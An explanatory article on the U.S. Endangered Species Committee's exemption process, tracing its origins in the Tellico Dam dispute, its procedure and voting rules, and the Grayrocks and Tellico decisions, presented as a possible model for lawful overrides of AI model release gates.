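# The Endangered Species Committee and its exemptions as a model for overriding AI release gates

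## The rule the committee can override, and why Congress created the committee

The Endangered Species Committee is a panel of senior United States officials that can let a federal project go ahead even though it is likely to drive a protected species to extinction. That power earned it the nickname the God Squad. Congress created it in 1978 by amending the Endangered Species Act of 1973. The U.S. Code's *Title 16—Conservation* gives seats to six officials: the Secretaries of the Interior (who chairs), Agriculture and the Army, the chair of the Council of Economic Advisers, and the heads of the Environmental Protection Agency and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration. The President adds one person from each affected state, and the state members share a single vote. The committee granted two exemptions between 1978 and 2025. In March 2026 it granted a third, for all federally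 regulated oil and gas activity in the Gulf of Mexico, under a national security clause that nobody had used before.

People who write rules for advanced AI now face a version of the problem Congress faced in 1978. A rule that keeps an AI model off the market until it passes safety checks will eventually block something that influential people badly want. Someone then has to decide whether the rule can be lawfully overridden, who controls the override, and how difficult that should be. For endangered species, Congress's ordinary answer was an exemption procedure that is slow, public and demanding. The question is whether a similar procedure would work for AI.

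### The no-jeopardy rule and consultation

The committee can set aside section 7(a)(2) of the Act, the no-jeopardy rule. This rule requires every federal agency to ensure that any action it authorizes, funds or carries out is not likely to jeopardize the continued existence of a listed species, one the government has formally classed as endangered or threatened. It also bars actions likely to destroy or adversely modify a listed species' critical habitat, the areas the government has designated as essential to it. The rule binds only federal agencies, but it also affects much private business, because approving or funding a private project counts as a federal action, as Kranz (2026) explains in *When National Security Meets Endangered Species*.

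Agencies comply through a review called consultation. If a federal agency wants to build a bridge, for example, it first asks the relevant wildlife agency (the Fish and Wildlife Service or, mostly for marine life, the National Marine Fisheries Service) whether any listed species may live in the area. If so, the agency planning the bridge prepares a biological assessment, normally within 180 days, to identify the species the bridge is likely to affect. If the assessment indicates harm, the two agencies enter formal consultation, which by default lasts up to 90 days. At the end, the wildlife agency issues a biological opinion, a written statement that explains how the bridge would affect the species and its habitat and gives the evidence for that view.

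If the opinion finds no jeopardy, the bridge can go ahead. If it finds jeopardy, the wildlife agency must suggest any reasonable and prudent alternatives, which are changed versions of the project that it believes would avoid jeopardy. *Endangered Species Act (ESA)* (Congressional Research Service, 2017) gives a change of season, size or extent as typical examples, and reports that agencies usually accept them. Almost every consultation ends with either a finding of no jeopardy or an accepted alternative. In a few cases, the agency replies that the alternative would defeat the purpose of its project. In even fewer, the wildlife agency finds jeopardy and has no alternative to offer. An exemption comes into question only in these last two situations.

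A separate part of the Act forbids anyone to "take" a listed animal, which includes killing, harming or harassing it. If a project would take some animals without jeopardizing the species, the wildlife agency issues an incidental take statement, which allows this as long as the builder follows stated measures to limit the take.

### The snail darter and the Tellico Dam

As Congress first wrote it, the no-jeopardy rule had no exemption. For several years it was unclear whether the rule was really that strict, and the federal appeals courts disagreed. *The Exemption Process under the Endangered Species Act* (Des Rosiers, 1991) describes two conflicting rulings. One court, in a case about a Missouri dam and the Indiana bat, held that the agency building the dam could weigh the dam's benefits against the environmental loss and make the final decision itself. Another court refused to allow that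 kind of weighing in a case about a highway through the habitat of the Mississippi sandhill crane.

The U.S. Supreme Court settled the matter in *TVA v. Hill* (1978). The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned corporation, had begun building the Tellico Dam on the Little Tennessee River in 1967. In 1973 David Etnier, a fish biologist at the University of Tennessee, found the snail darter, a previously unknown three-inch perch, in the river. Congress passed the Endangered Species Act about four months later. In 1975 the Secretary of the Interior listed the fish as endangered and concluded that the reservoir would destroy all of its known habitat. Local residents and conservation groups sued in February 1976, after TVA had built most of the dam.

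The trial judge accepted that the dam would probably wipe out the fish but declined to stop the project. It was about 80 percent complete, and he saw no alternative except scrapping it, which would waste about $53 million of the $78 million already spent. The appeals court reversed his decision. It held that the harm from losing a form of life did not depend on whether a dam was 50 or 90 percent complete.

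The Supreme Court agreed with the appeals court by six votes to three. TVA no longer seriously disputed that operating the dam would wipe out the fish's known population or destroy its habitat. Chief Justice Warren Burger held that nothing could outweigh that, because the wording of the rule "admits of no exception." His strongest evidence was that a 1966 law had told agencies to protect species only "insofar as is practicable and consistent with" their primary purposes, and Congress had dropped that kind of language in 1973. He took this to mean that Congress intended to halt extinctions "whatever the cost," and that judges had no authority to make "such fine utilitarian calculations" about a fish and a dam that had by then cost more than $100 million. Congress had continued to fund the dam every year, but the Court held that an appropriation does not implicitly repeal another law.

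Burger reasoned that weighing the competing interests was up to elected officials, who had already done it, so the Court did not decide whether stopping the dam was wise. Justice Lewis Powell, dissenting, thought the Court should have interpreted the Act with some common sense, and predicted that Congress would amend it. Congress did so less than five months after the decision.

### How Congress answered

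Senators had proposed such a committee before the Supreme Court ruled. On 13 and 14 April 1978, days before the Court heard argument, a Senate subcommittee held hearings on a bill to let an interagency committee grant exemptions (U.S. Senate, *Amending the Endangered Species Act of 1973*, 1978). The bill's sponsors included John Culver, a Democrat from Iowa, and Howard Baker, a Republican from Tennessee, where the dam stood.

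*Endangered Species Act Amendments of 1978* (Ganong, 1979) reviews the alternatives Congress had to creating the committee. Congress could have exempted every project already under way, but that would have given up whatever species lived on those sites without anyone weighing their loss against the loss of the project or reducing the damage. It could have passed a separate law for each hard case, but critics objected that Congress was overburdened and slow, and might be out of session when a defense project ran into the rule. The caseload was also growing, with the Fish and Wildlife Service expecting 20,000 consultations in fiscal year 1979, against about 4,500 in all the years before. A third proposal would have let the President decide, which would have exposed the decision to politics. A fourth, which never attracted much support, would have let "insignificant" species die out if they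 met five tests, one being that humans felt no strong moral duty to save them.

Senator John Stennis of Mississippi made the most direct attack on the rule, proposing to restore the "practicable" wording. According to the League of Conservation Voters' *Endangered Species Act* (1978), his amendment would also have let agency heads exempt their own projects, which environmentalists compared to "putting the fox in charge of the hen house." The Senate rejected it on 18 July by 76 votes to 22. The next day it passed the Culver-Baker bill by 94 to 3, according to Voteview's *Key Vote 95th Congress > Senate > Vote 861* (1978). The two votes are good evidence for des Rosiers's reading: senators who wanted some flexibility chose a narrow exception for single projects over a weaker rule for all of them.

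The House was less patient and voted to exempt Tellico outright. Negotiators from the two chambers took that out and sent the dam to the new committee on a shortened timetable. (The committee unanimously refused an exemption in January 1979, and Congress ordered the dam's completion anyway later that year.)

Congress also changed the rule itself, weakening it in some ways and strengthening it in others. The 1978 law let the government consider economic impact when designating critical habitat, and it narrowed the definition of a species for invertebrates. In 1979 Congress required agencies to ensure only that their actions were "not likely to" jeopardize a species, where before they had to ensure that the actions did not. But the 1978 law also introduced the biological assessment and barred agencies, once consultation has begun, from making any "irreversible or irretrievable commitment of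 resources" that would close off the alternatives. This prevented an agency from continuing to build during the review and then arguing that it was too late to stop.

### What the sponsors wanted, and who objected

The Senate committee behind the bill said it wanted to add flexibility without damaging consultation, which it regarded as the part of the Act that resolved most conflicts. A less obvious reason was an allegation by the General Accounting Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, that the Fish and Wildlife Service had sometimes held off listing a species for fear that a conflict would provoke Congress into weakening the rule. If so, a rule with no exceptions was protecting fewer species than it appeared to, and a narrow exception might lead officials to apply it more fully. This was only an allegation, and the office had not yet published its full report when Ganong wrote.

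The sponsors also wanted the decision made by people who could look beyond a single agency's options. In consultation, an agency considers alternatives within its own powers and its project's aims, whereas the committee was to consider every available alternative, including ones that another agency would have to carry out. They also meant exemptions to be hard to get. Culver told the Senate that with five of seven votes required and the seats allotted as they were, "the presumption in favor of protection of the species is overwhelming." He was describing the Senate's version of the committee, which included the chair of the Council on Environmental Quality. The enacted law kept the five-vote threshold but replaced that chair with the chair of the Council of Economic Advisers, which must weaken the presumption somewhat.

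Congress gave conflicting guidance on what the committee should weigh. The negotiators who settled the final text told it to decide whether a project was clearly better than alternatives that would spare the species, and warned it not to balance the project's benefits against the species' value. But in an earlier report, the Senate committee had wanted the species' ecological, scientific and aesthetic value to count in any final decision. Ganong notes that newspapers missed the negotiators' warning, and later accounts often describe the process as simply balancing the species against the project. The negotiators' approach seems sounder. A 1973 House report had called the value of the genetic heritage at stake "incalculable," and weighing that value against a dam would require the committee to make the calculation the Supreme Court had refused to make.

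The main objection to the committee was that it was unnecessary. Senator Gaylord Nelson of Wisconsin argued that Tellico was no evidence against the Act, because TVA should never have started the dam. The project was weak even on its own terms. It would have supplied about 0.1 percent of the electricity in TVA's system, and its justification relied on buying up farmland and reselling it at a profit. Defenders of the Act added that, of the 4,500 consultations so far, officials had settled all but 124 informally and all but three by administrative means. In his signing statement, *Endangered Species Act Amendments of 1978*, President Jimmy Carter (1978) agreed that the new process was "not necessary." The consultation figures show that deadlock was very rare, but not how to resolve it when it happened. By the summer of 1978, one deadlock was threatening the survival of the whole Act, whose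 funding ran out that September.

Senator Jake Garn of Utah complained that the bar for an exemption was so high that "the man-made project is sure to lose." Some commentators worried that agencies would bargain less seriously in consultation once they knew an exemption was possible. Ganong thought this unlikely, because an agency had to show that it had consulted in good faith before the committee would hear its case. Environmental groups would have preferred no change, but accepted the Culver-Baker bill as fair protection.

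The Senate's bill let the National Security Council ask the committee to take up an application at once if a critical military installation was at stake. The final law went further and requires the committee to grant any exemption that the Secretary of Defense finds necessary for national security. This was a reversal from 1973, when Representative John Dingell, who managed the original bill in the House, used Air Force bombing near the whooping cranes of the Texas coast as an example of what the rule would force the military to change. In his statement, Carter asked the Secretary to use the clause only in "grave circumstances posing a clear and immediate threat," but the law does not include that limit.

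### AI release gates and overrides

An AI release gate is a rule that forbids releasing or using an AI model until it passes stated safety checks. An override is any lawful way to proceed despite the gate, such as an exemption like those the committee grants. Suppose a law forbids a company to release a model until tests show that it won't give a novice effective help with making a biological weapon. The model fails, but a health ministry wants it because it is also very good at designing vaccines. There is an override if the law lets a minister sign a waiver or a panel vote to allow the release. If the company releases the model without such permission, it breaks the law.

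The two rules are comparable because both forbid a harm that may be irreversible. Nobody can bring back an extinct fish, and a company that has published a model for anyone to download can't recall the copies. Penalties can't undo either loss, so the rule has to work beforehand, when the harm is still a forecast and the benefits of going ahead are easy to see. That is also when people demand exceptions. At Tellico the demands were loudest once the dam was nearly finished, and a developer whose model fails its last test will likewise have spent most of the money. The parallel is weaker because a model's harm is easier to dispute. TVA conceded in court that closing its dam would devastate the snail darter, whereas a developer whose model fails a safety test may well argue that the test is wrong.

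## The ordinary route to an exemption, step by step

The exemption procedure opens only after the wildlife agency has found jeopardy in a biological opinion. The committee then decides only whether the project should go ahead despite the harm. None of its findings depends on whether the opinion is correct, so an applicant can't win an exemption by disputing the biology and has to do that in consultation or in court.

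Congress set out the steps in section 7 of the Act and shortened them in 1982. In 1985, the Interior and Commerce departments added detailed regulations, which are still in force.

### The application

Under the U.S. Code, three kinds of applicant can seek an exemption: the federal agency behind the project, the governor of the state where it would happen, and a person or company that needs a federal permit or license for it. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Part 450—General Provisions*, a person or company qualifies only if an agency has already refused the permit or license primarily because of the no-jeopardy rule.

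An agency that does not want to use the alternatives offered by the wildlife agency may still apply for an exemption, according to the Congressional Research Service's *ESA “God Squad” Exemption for Gulf Oil and Gas Activities*. But the committee can't grant one while a reasonable and prudent alternative exists, so the applicant would have to persuade five members that the alternatives offered are not reasonable or prudent.

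Agencies and governors must apply within 90 days after consultation ends, and permit applicants within 90 days after the final refusal. The application goes to the Secretary of the Interior or the Secretary of Commerce ("the Secretary" in the rules), depending on which department is responsible for the species.

The applicant pays for most of the economic and legal analysis at this point, before anyone has agreed to hear the case. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Part 451—Application Procedure* (1985) requires a full argument on nearly every point the committee will later decide: what the project's benefits are, why they clearly outweigh those of each alternative considered, why none of those alternatives is reasonable and prudent, and why the project is in the public interest and matters to a region or the nation. The applicant must also propose ways to limit the damage and list the resources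 committed since consultation began.

The Secretary has 10 days to reject an incomplete application. The applicant can correct and resubmit it, but only within the original 90 days, so one who files in the last week may not have time to resubmit. The rules did not go through the usual federal clearance for paperwork because the drafters expected fewer than ten respondents a year.

The Secretary must also promptly publish a summary of the application in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, so the public learns at the start that an agency wants an exemption.

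### The threshold test

Within 20 days of receiving the application, the Secretary decides whether it can proceed. At this stage the Secretary considers how the agency and the applicant have behaved, and the merits of the project are considered later. They must have consulted in good faith and made a serious effort to find and fairly consider changes or alternatives that would spare the species. They must have carried out any biological assessment the Act required. As far as the Secretary can tell in that time, they must also not have irreversibly committed resources in a way that rules out the alternatives.

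eCFR's *Part 452—Consideration of Application by the Secretary* (1985), which contains the federal rules for this stage, requires the applicant to prove all of this. If it fails on any point, the process ends, though the applicant can challenge the denial in court.

Under this test, a highway agency that rejects every alternative route without studying any of them has probably lost its chance of an exemption, however valuable the highway is. An agency that might want an exemption therefore has to do serious work on alternatives during consultation and keep the records to prove it.

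The rule on commitments delays the applicant. Des Rosiers suggests that a strict reading could forbid even preliminary construction. The committee checks compliance again before it grants an exemption, so the applicant must keep the project open to change until the committee decides.

Until 1982 a three-person review board applied this test. The Secretary of the Interior appointed one member, the President appointed another, and the third was an administrative law judge, an official who runs trial-like hearings inside the executive branch. The board also had to confirm that the conflict was irresolvable. Congress abolished the board to speed up the process, but this also made the process somewhat less independent. The Fish and Wildlife Service belongs to the Interior Department, so the Secretary of the Interior now judges whether an applicant dealt fairly with the department's own staff.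 The Secretary of Commerce has the same conflict with the National Marine Fisheries Service. The regulations bar employees who took part in the consultation from advising on the decision, except openly as witnesses or counsel. That helps, but it doesn't separate the Secretary from the department's policies. The Secretary can still use the test to stop an unwelcome project early, or interpret good faith generously to help a favored one.

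### The hearing and the report

If the application passes, the Secretary confers with the committee's members and arranges a formal hearing. An administrative law judge presides, and neither the judge nor the technical staff may work under anyone who took part in the consultation. The applicant, the federal agency responsible for the project and the wildlife agency are all parties. Others, such as a conservation group or a timber company, can ask to join, but they must state their interest and show that their participation would help settle the issues.

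The hearing works much like a trial without a jury. The applicant must produce evidence on the criteria for an exemption. The parties can object, offer rebuttal evidence and cross-examine witnesses. The judge can issue subpoenas for testimony and documents. Federal restrictions on private contacts with decision-makers apply to both the hearing and the report that follows. The public can attend and read the record.

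This is probably the most expensive step, and many parties share the cost. The applicant needs lawyers, economists and biologists whose work will survive cross-examination. The agency has to hand over the information the judge requests. Intervenors have to find the money and expertise to take part. The government supplies the judge and technical staff, and other agencies may lend people free of charge. For the whole exemption process, Congress at first authorized $600,000 a year for fiscal years 1979 to 1982. The hearing on the Oregon timber sales that led to the 1992 exemption lasted from 8 to 30 January, according to the *First Amended Complaint for Vacatur and Declaratory Relief* (2026) from NRDC, an environmental group challenging the 2026 exemption.

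The money pays for a hearing that tests the applicant's numbers. An agency can announce in a press release that a dam will create 5,000 jobs without justifying the figure, but at the hearing an opponent's lawyer can ask the agency's economist how many of those jobs would exist without the dam.

When the record closes, the judge certifies it and sends it to the Secretary, who may order it reopened if something is missing. The Secretary then uses the record to write a report for the committee. The report must discuss the alternatives, the benefits of the project and of each alternative, possible mitigation, and any forbidden commitment of resources. It must also summarize the evidence on the public interest and on the project's regional or national significance. The law does not require a recommendation. The hearing and the report must both be finished within 140 days of the threshold decision,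 unless the Secretary and the applicant agree on a different period.

### What the committee has to find

The committee must decide within 30 days of receiving the report. It can rely on the report, the hearing record and any other evidence it receives. If the chair or any four members think more evidence is needed, the committee can invite written submissions or hold its own informal public hearing, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Part 453—Endangered Species Committee* (1985). It can also issue subpoenas.

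To grant an exemption, at least five members must agree on all of the following:

- There is no reasonable and prudent alternative to the project.
- The project's benefits clearly outweigh those of alternative courses of action that would conserve the species or its critical habitat, and the project is in the public interest.
- The project is of regional or national significance.
- Neither the agency nor the applicant has made a forbidden irreversible commitment of resources.

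As the sponsors intended, the search for alternatives is wider here than in consultation, and under the regulations even doing nothing counts as an alternative. An agency that wants to build a reservoir to supply a city with water might therefore be denied an exemption because the city's leaking pipes could be fixed instead, even if the agency has no authority over the pipes.

The first two findings are hard to reconcile. If no reasonable and prudent alternative exists, the committee seems to have nothing to compare the project's benefits with, especially since the regulations define "alternative courses of action" as all reasonable and prudent alternatives. The first finding is probably best read as concerning other ways of getting what the project would provide, and the comparison as covering everything else the government could do with the site, including leaving it alone. The Tellico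 decision fits this reading. The committee refused the exemption because the dam's benefits did not clearly outweigh those of developing the valley around a free-flowing river, which would have meant removing part of the dam.

The word "clearly" favors the species, because a dam worth only slightly more than the best alternative should not get an exemption. The law doesn't say how large the margin must be, and the regulations count intangible benefits, such as cultural and environmental ones, so no formula can settle the matter. The members have a lot of room for judgment, even though they must grant the exemption once five of them have made the findings and set the mitigation.

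They have to exercise that judgment in public. All the committee's meetings and records are open, and the chair ordinarily gives at least 15 days' notice of a meeting. Five members make a quorum. Deputies can stand in for routine business, but they can't vote and don't count toward the quorum for the final vote, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Committee meetings* (1985). So at least five senior officials must attend in person and put their names to a decision that may wipe out a species, which takes little of their time but could damage their reputations. The committee then has to put its decision in writing and, as eCFR's *Committee review and final determinations* requires, publish it in the Federal Register.

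Anyone who objects has 90 days to petition a federal appeals court, without the 60 days' warning that the Act normally requires before a lawsuit. The committee must then give the court its record. (How closely judges have looked at these steps is a separate subject.)

### The calendar

The table shows the latest date for each step if an agency or governor applies and nobody extends a deadline.

| Step | Time allowed | Latest day after consultation ends |
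|---|---|---|
| Applicant files | 90 days from the end of consultation | 90 |
| Secretary rejects an incomplete application | 10 days from receipt | 100 |
| Secretary completes the threshold test | 20 days from receipt | 110 |
| President appoints the state members | 30 days from application | 120 |
| Secretary of State objects under a treaty | 60 days from application | 150 |
| Secretary holds the hearing and submits the report | 140 days from the threshold decision | 250 |
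| Committee decides | 30 days from the report | 280 |
| Opponents petition a court | 90 days from the decision | 370 |

The Congressional Research Service also counts 280 days to a decision. The first 90 are the applicant's time to file, so an applicant who files at once can have an answer within 190. With another 180 days for the biological assessment and 90 for formal consultation before the application, about 18 months could pass between the start of the assessment and the committee's decision. The Secretary and the applicant can agree to extend the deadlines for the threshold test and the report, but the law provides no extension for the committee's own 30 days.

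The process was slower before 1982. The review board had 60 days for the threshold test and another 180 for its report, and the committee then had 90 days to decide. That comes to 330 days, not counting the time it took to appoint the board, compared with 190 now.

The applicant bears most of the cost of waiting, and may have to pay interest and keep contractors on hold. This is tolerable for a large dam that takes a decade to build, as Tellico did, but 190 days could be as bad as a refusal for a project with a short season or an expiring contract.

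### Five votes out of seven

Federal officials hold six of the committee's seven votes, and the members from the affected states decide among themselves how to cast the seventh. If no state is affected, under the regulations the President appoints someone with relevant expertise from a list the Secretary supplies.

Any three votes are enough to block an exemption, so the Interior Department, the Environmental Protection Agency and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, which all have conservation duties, could together stop a project. That may be part of why Senator Culver was so confident that the seats favored the species.

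The effect of the five-vote threshold depends on the members making up their own minds. Suppose each of the seven votes yes with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of at least five yes votes is the sum, for *k* = 5, 6 and 7, of C(7,*k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(7 − *k*), where C(7,*k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* members out of seven. For *p* = 0.3, the three terms are about 0.0250, 0.0036 and 0.0002, which add up to 0.029, so an applicant with a 30 percent chance of persuading any one member has only about a 3 percent chance of an exemption. With a simple majority of four votes, the chance would be about 13 percent.

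Now suppose the six federal members always vote together, with probability 0.3 of voting yes. The exemption gets six votes and passes if they vote yes, and gets at most one vote and fails if they vote no. The chance of approval is therefore 0.3, ten times as high as before, and the state members' vote never changes the outcome.

| Chance of a yes | Approval if all seven vote independently | Approval if the six federal members vote together |
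|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| 0.9 | 0.97 | 0.90 |

Voting together increases the chance of an exemption most when a typical member leans toward voting no, which is when the threshold should protect a species most. Once a typical member's chance of voting yes exceeds about 0.75, voting together makes an exemption less likely, because the members may all vote no.

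Bloc voting removes much of the protection even when only some federal members take part. If four of them vote as a group and the other two and the state seat decide independently, approval requires the group and at least one of the other three. If the group and each of the other three have a 0.3 chance of voting yes, the chance of approval is 0.3 × (1 − 0.7³), or about 0.20. That is lower than the 0.30 chance when all six federal members vote together, but still about seven times the chance when all seven members vote independently.

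The President appoints and can dismiss all six federal members, and also appoints the state members. The Congressional Research Service says the President chooses them from a state's list, but the statute requires only that the President consider any recommendations the governors make. The five-vote rule is therefore a check when the administration is divided and officials defend their own departments' missions, but a much weaker one when the President has already decided to grant an exemption. The species' protection then depends on the rest of the procedure, which forces the administration to produce evidence, face cross-examination and defend its findings in court.

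The voting record can't show how often members act as a group. The committee was unanimous in both of its 1979 cases, refusing an exemption for Tellico and granting one for the Grayrocks Dam in Wyoming, but members who independently hear the same strong evidence will also tend to agree. The March 2026 vote was also unanimous, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Endangered Species Committee Exempts Oil and Gas Activities in the Gulf*. That vote is even weaker evidence of members acting as a group, because they voted under the security clause, which dictates the result.

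### Paying for the damage

Whenever it grants an exemption, the committee must also set reasonable measures to limit the harm, such as breeding the animals in captivity, moving them elsewhere, or buying and improving other habitat. The applicant must pay for these measures and either carry them out or ask the Secretary to do so. The project can't start until the measures have been authorized, and their funding must keep pace with the funding for the rest of the project.

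The Congressional Research Service points out that the law does not distinguish between types of applicant when assigning the cost of mitigation. A governor who applied on behalf of a federal project would therefore have to pay that cost, possibly for as long as the project lasts. When a federal agency applies, taxpayers pay for the mitigation.

The regulations limit mitigation measures to those that are reasonable in cost and technologically available. The statute also excludes mitigation costs from the project's official benefit-cost ratio, although they count toward its total cost. So a dam that just passes a benefit-cost test will still pass after the committee adds several million dollars of habitat work.

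The applicant must report on its progress every year to the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office, until it has completed all the measures. The council announces each report in the Federal Register so that the public can read it. Reporting can continue for years, and des Rosiers cites a report on Grayrocks from January 1988, nine years after that exemption.

### How long an exemption lasts

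An exemption is normally permanent. As long as the agency has done a biological assessment, the exemption covers every listed species the project might affect, including ones the assessment missed. It also lifts the ban on take for anything necessary to carry out the project.

The committee can reopen the matter only if the Secretary finds that the project would cause the extinction of a species that the consultation or the assessment overlooked. The committee must then meet within 30 days, and it has 60 days to decide that the exemption should not be permanent. During those 60 days, the holder must not do anything that would cause the extinction. The exemption stands even if new research shows that the species that prompted the application has far worse prospects than the committee believed.

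The exemption applies only to the project, so the wildlife agency must still try to help the species recover. With less habitat left, the agency may have to be stricter about other projects in what remains. Some of the burden of an exemption can therefore fall on farmers, builders and agencies that had no part in it.

### Treaties and disasters

Two other provisions let someone outside the committee decide. Under section 7(i), the Secretary of State can bar the committee from considering an application by certifying, after a review and a hearing, that the exemption and the project would violate a treaty or other international obligation. This could matter for many birds, because treaties with Canada and Mexico cover nearly all migratory bird species in the United States.

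The Secretary of State has 60 days from the application, but the report that describes the project in full may not arrive until day 160, so the State Department would have to hold its own hearing and reach a conclusion without it. It is unclear what would happen if the Secretary of State blocked an exemption that the Secretary of Defense had found necessary under the security clause, because each provision applies "notwithstanding any other provision" of the Act and neither refers to the other.

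Section 7(p) lets the President personally make the necessary findings in places declared major disaster areas by the President, and the committee has to accept them. The power covers only the repair or replacement of a public facility, substantially as it was before the disaster. The President must determine that the work is necessary to prevent the disaster from recurring and to reduce the potential loss of life, and that the emergency leaves no time for the ordinary procedure. Rebuilding a levee that a flood has destroyed could qualify, but building a new and larger one probably could not. Nobody had used the power by 2017, according to the Congressional Research Service, which found it unclear whether the committee would have to meet.

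## The six applications made before 2026 and how they ended

The Congressional Research Service counts six attempts to win an exemption between 1978 and 2017, and nobody made another before 2026. The committee decided three of them, and the other three ended before it could vote.

| Project | Species at risk | Year begun | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grayrocks Dam, Wyoming | Whooping crane | 1978 | Exempted in 1979, with conditions |
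| Tellico Dam, Tennessee | Snail darter | 1978 | Refused in 1979; Congress then ordered the dam's completion |
| Pittston oil refinery, Maine | Bald eagle, right whale, humpback whale | 1979 | Apparently abandoned in 1982 |
| Barge dock, Illinois | Orange-footed pearly mussel | 1985 | Withdrawn in 1986 |
| Dredging of Alligator Pass, Florida | Manatee | 1986 | Withdrawn in 1986 |
| 44 timber sales, Oregon | Northern spotted owl | 1991 | 13 sales exempted in 1992; request withdrawn in 1993 |

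Only the timber sales went through the full ordinary process. Nobody applied for an exemption for either dam. Congress sent both straight to the committee in the 1978 law, without the threshold test, and did not require the members to make a finding on regional or national significance because it thought the answer was obvious. It also gave them 90 days to decide. If they had not decided by 8 February 1979, both dams would have become exempt automatically.

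### Grayrocks Dam

The Grayrocks Dam was meant to store water from the Laramie River in Wyoming to cool a $1.6 billion coal-fired power station. The Laramie feeds the Platte River system, where whooping cranes stop to rest and feed in Nebraska, nearly 300 miles downstream, on their spring flight from Texas to Canada. The species had fallen to 15 birds in 1941. By 1978 about 100 lived in the wild, and 75 of them relied on the Platte and its tributaries, according to the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Whooping Cranes and the Grayrocks Dam Can Coexist, Interior Agency Says* (1978). The cranes roost on sandbars and in shallow water, away from tall plants. When the river carries less water, its channel narrows, and willows and cottonwoods spread. Cranes that lose their resting places may die on the way or reach Canada too weak to lay eggs.

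The dam's share of this harm was small. It would use about 23,000 acre-feet of water a year (an acre-foot covers one acre to a depth of one foot), roughly 2 percent of the river's flow at a point upstream of the cranes. The wildlife agency was worried about the combined effect of Grayrocks and four other projects, which together would take nearly 172,000 acre-feet a year by 2000, or almost 20 percent of the flow. The committee's staff noted that even the cause of the narrowing was uncertain, because the South Platte had also narrowed despite having far fewer dams.

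Nebraska, whose farmers also wanted the water, sued in 1976 along with two conservation groups. In October 1978 a federal court held that the Army Corps of Engineers, which had issued a permit for the dam, and the Rural Electrification Administration, which had guaranteed loans for it, had violated the consultation rules. Under a settlement reached on 4 December, the power project would use no more than 23,250 acre-feet a year, release set amounts of water at critical times, replace water that a nearby irrigation district was withdrawing, and put $7.5 million into a permanent trust fund to maintain and improve the cranes' habitat.

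The Fish and Wildlife Service released its biological opinion four days later, before the committee took up the case. It found that the dam would probably harm the cranes' habitat, but that the project could offset the harm by replacing all the water it used or by setting up a large enough trust fund.

The parties still needed the committee, because they had made their settlement conditional on its either granting an exemption or deciding that the dam didn't need one. The transcript of the meeting on 23 January 1979, published by the Department of the Interior (1979), records the four choices that the staff put to the members:

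- Do nothing. The dam would become exempt on 8 February, with no duties toward the cranes.
- Decide that the dam needed no exemption. This would satisfy the settlement and keep the no-jeopardy rule in force for the future.
- Refuse an exemption, on the ground that the dam as modified by the settlement was itself a reasonable and prudent alternative. The dam could still go ahead, but the refusal might void the settlement, which had not provided for one.
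- Grant an exemption and make the settlement's terms compulsory.

The members unanimously chose the last option. To do so, they had to find that the project had no reasonable and prudent alternative, which is hard to reconcile with the biological opinion or with the third choice on their own staff's list. They probably did so because an exemption gave the government a legal means of enforcing the settlement's terms, which nobody in the room opposed.

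The committee therefore mostly ratified a deal. *The 1978 Amendments to the Endangered Species Act* (1979), a legal analysis, called the result a "foregone conclusion." Richard Frank, who voted as head of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, thanked the parties for making the case "relatively easy." Nebraska, which had brought the lawsuit, shared the state vote with Wyoming, and both supported the exemption.

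The members did add one safeguard, so that the cranes' protection no longer depended on a private agreement. Before the vote, Frank asked whether the conditions would bind the project even if the settlement fell through in court, and Agriculture Secretary Bob Bergland, who had made the motion, said they would. This was a real concern, because the appeals court did not approve the settlement until February. The committee's written order also made the power project pay for the measures, according to the Department of the Interior's *Endangered Species Committee Completes Report on Grayrocks and Tellico* (1979).

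### Tellico Dam

At the same meeting, the committee took up Tellico, the most prominent project ever to come before it. The dam was about 95 percent complete, and Tennessee's whole congressional delegation wanted it finished. The delegation cited a postal poll in which 82 percent of respondents from the surrounding district agreed, although only about 13,000 of the 190,000 households had replied. TVA, however, took no side, so the project had no applicant arguing for it. TVA's board had not chosen between finishing the reservoir and its staff's alternative of removing the earthen part of the dam and developing the valley for farming and recreation.

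The committee's staff compared the two plans by their yearly benefits and costs. They left out money already spent on construction, since neither plan could recover it. They then turned each remaining lump sum *P* into an equal yearly cost *A* over *n* = 50 years at an interest rate *r*, using the standard formula:

*A* = *P* × *r* / (1 − (1 + *r*)^(−*n*))

TVA still had to spend $35.2 million to finish the reservoir, including $14.5 million on spillways that could handle a larger flood than the original design allowed for. This came to $2.43 million a year at 6⅝ percent, the government's rate for water projects, and upkeep added $0.76 million a year. TVA had already bought the land, but the staff still counted it as a cost because TVA could sell it for about $40 million. The land cost came to $4.03 million a year at 10 percent, the rate the staff used for private investment.

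| Millions of dollars a year | Reservoir | Free-flowing river |
|---|---|---|
| Measured benefits | 6.50 | 5.10 |
| Remaining construction and upkeep | 3.19 | 2.26 |
| Value of the land | 4.03 | 4.03 |
| Net | −0.72 | −1.19 |

The reservoir's main benefits were electricity ($2.70 million), recreation ($2.50 million) and flood control ($1.04 million). The river's were recreation ($3.10 million) and farming ($2 million). TVA had valued the reservoir's barge traffic at up to $620,000 a year, but the staff allowed only $100,000 because the area had no industry to use the barges. They also removed $340,000 for higher land prices. People pay more for land by a lake because they can enjoy the lake, and the staff had already counted that under recreation.

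In measured dollars, the reservoir was ahead by about half a million a year, but the committee unanimously refused the exemption. The law required the dam's benefits to clearly outweigh those of the alternative, and the staff had put no price on much of what the reservoir would destroy. It would have flooded a valley that had been home to the Cherokee, a fine trout stream, the only known habitat of the snail darter and most of 280 archaeological sites. Charles Schultze, chair of the Council of Economic Advisers, moved the refusal. He could not see how anyone could find that the dam's benefits clearly outweighed the river plan's, or that the river plan was not a reasonable alternative, and the exemption required both findings.

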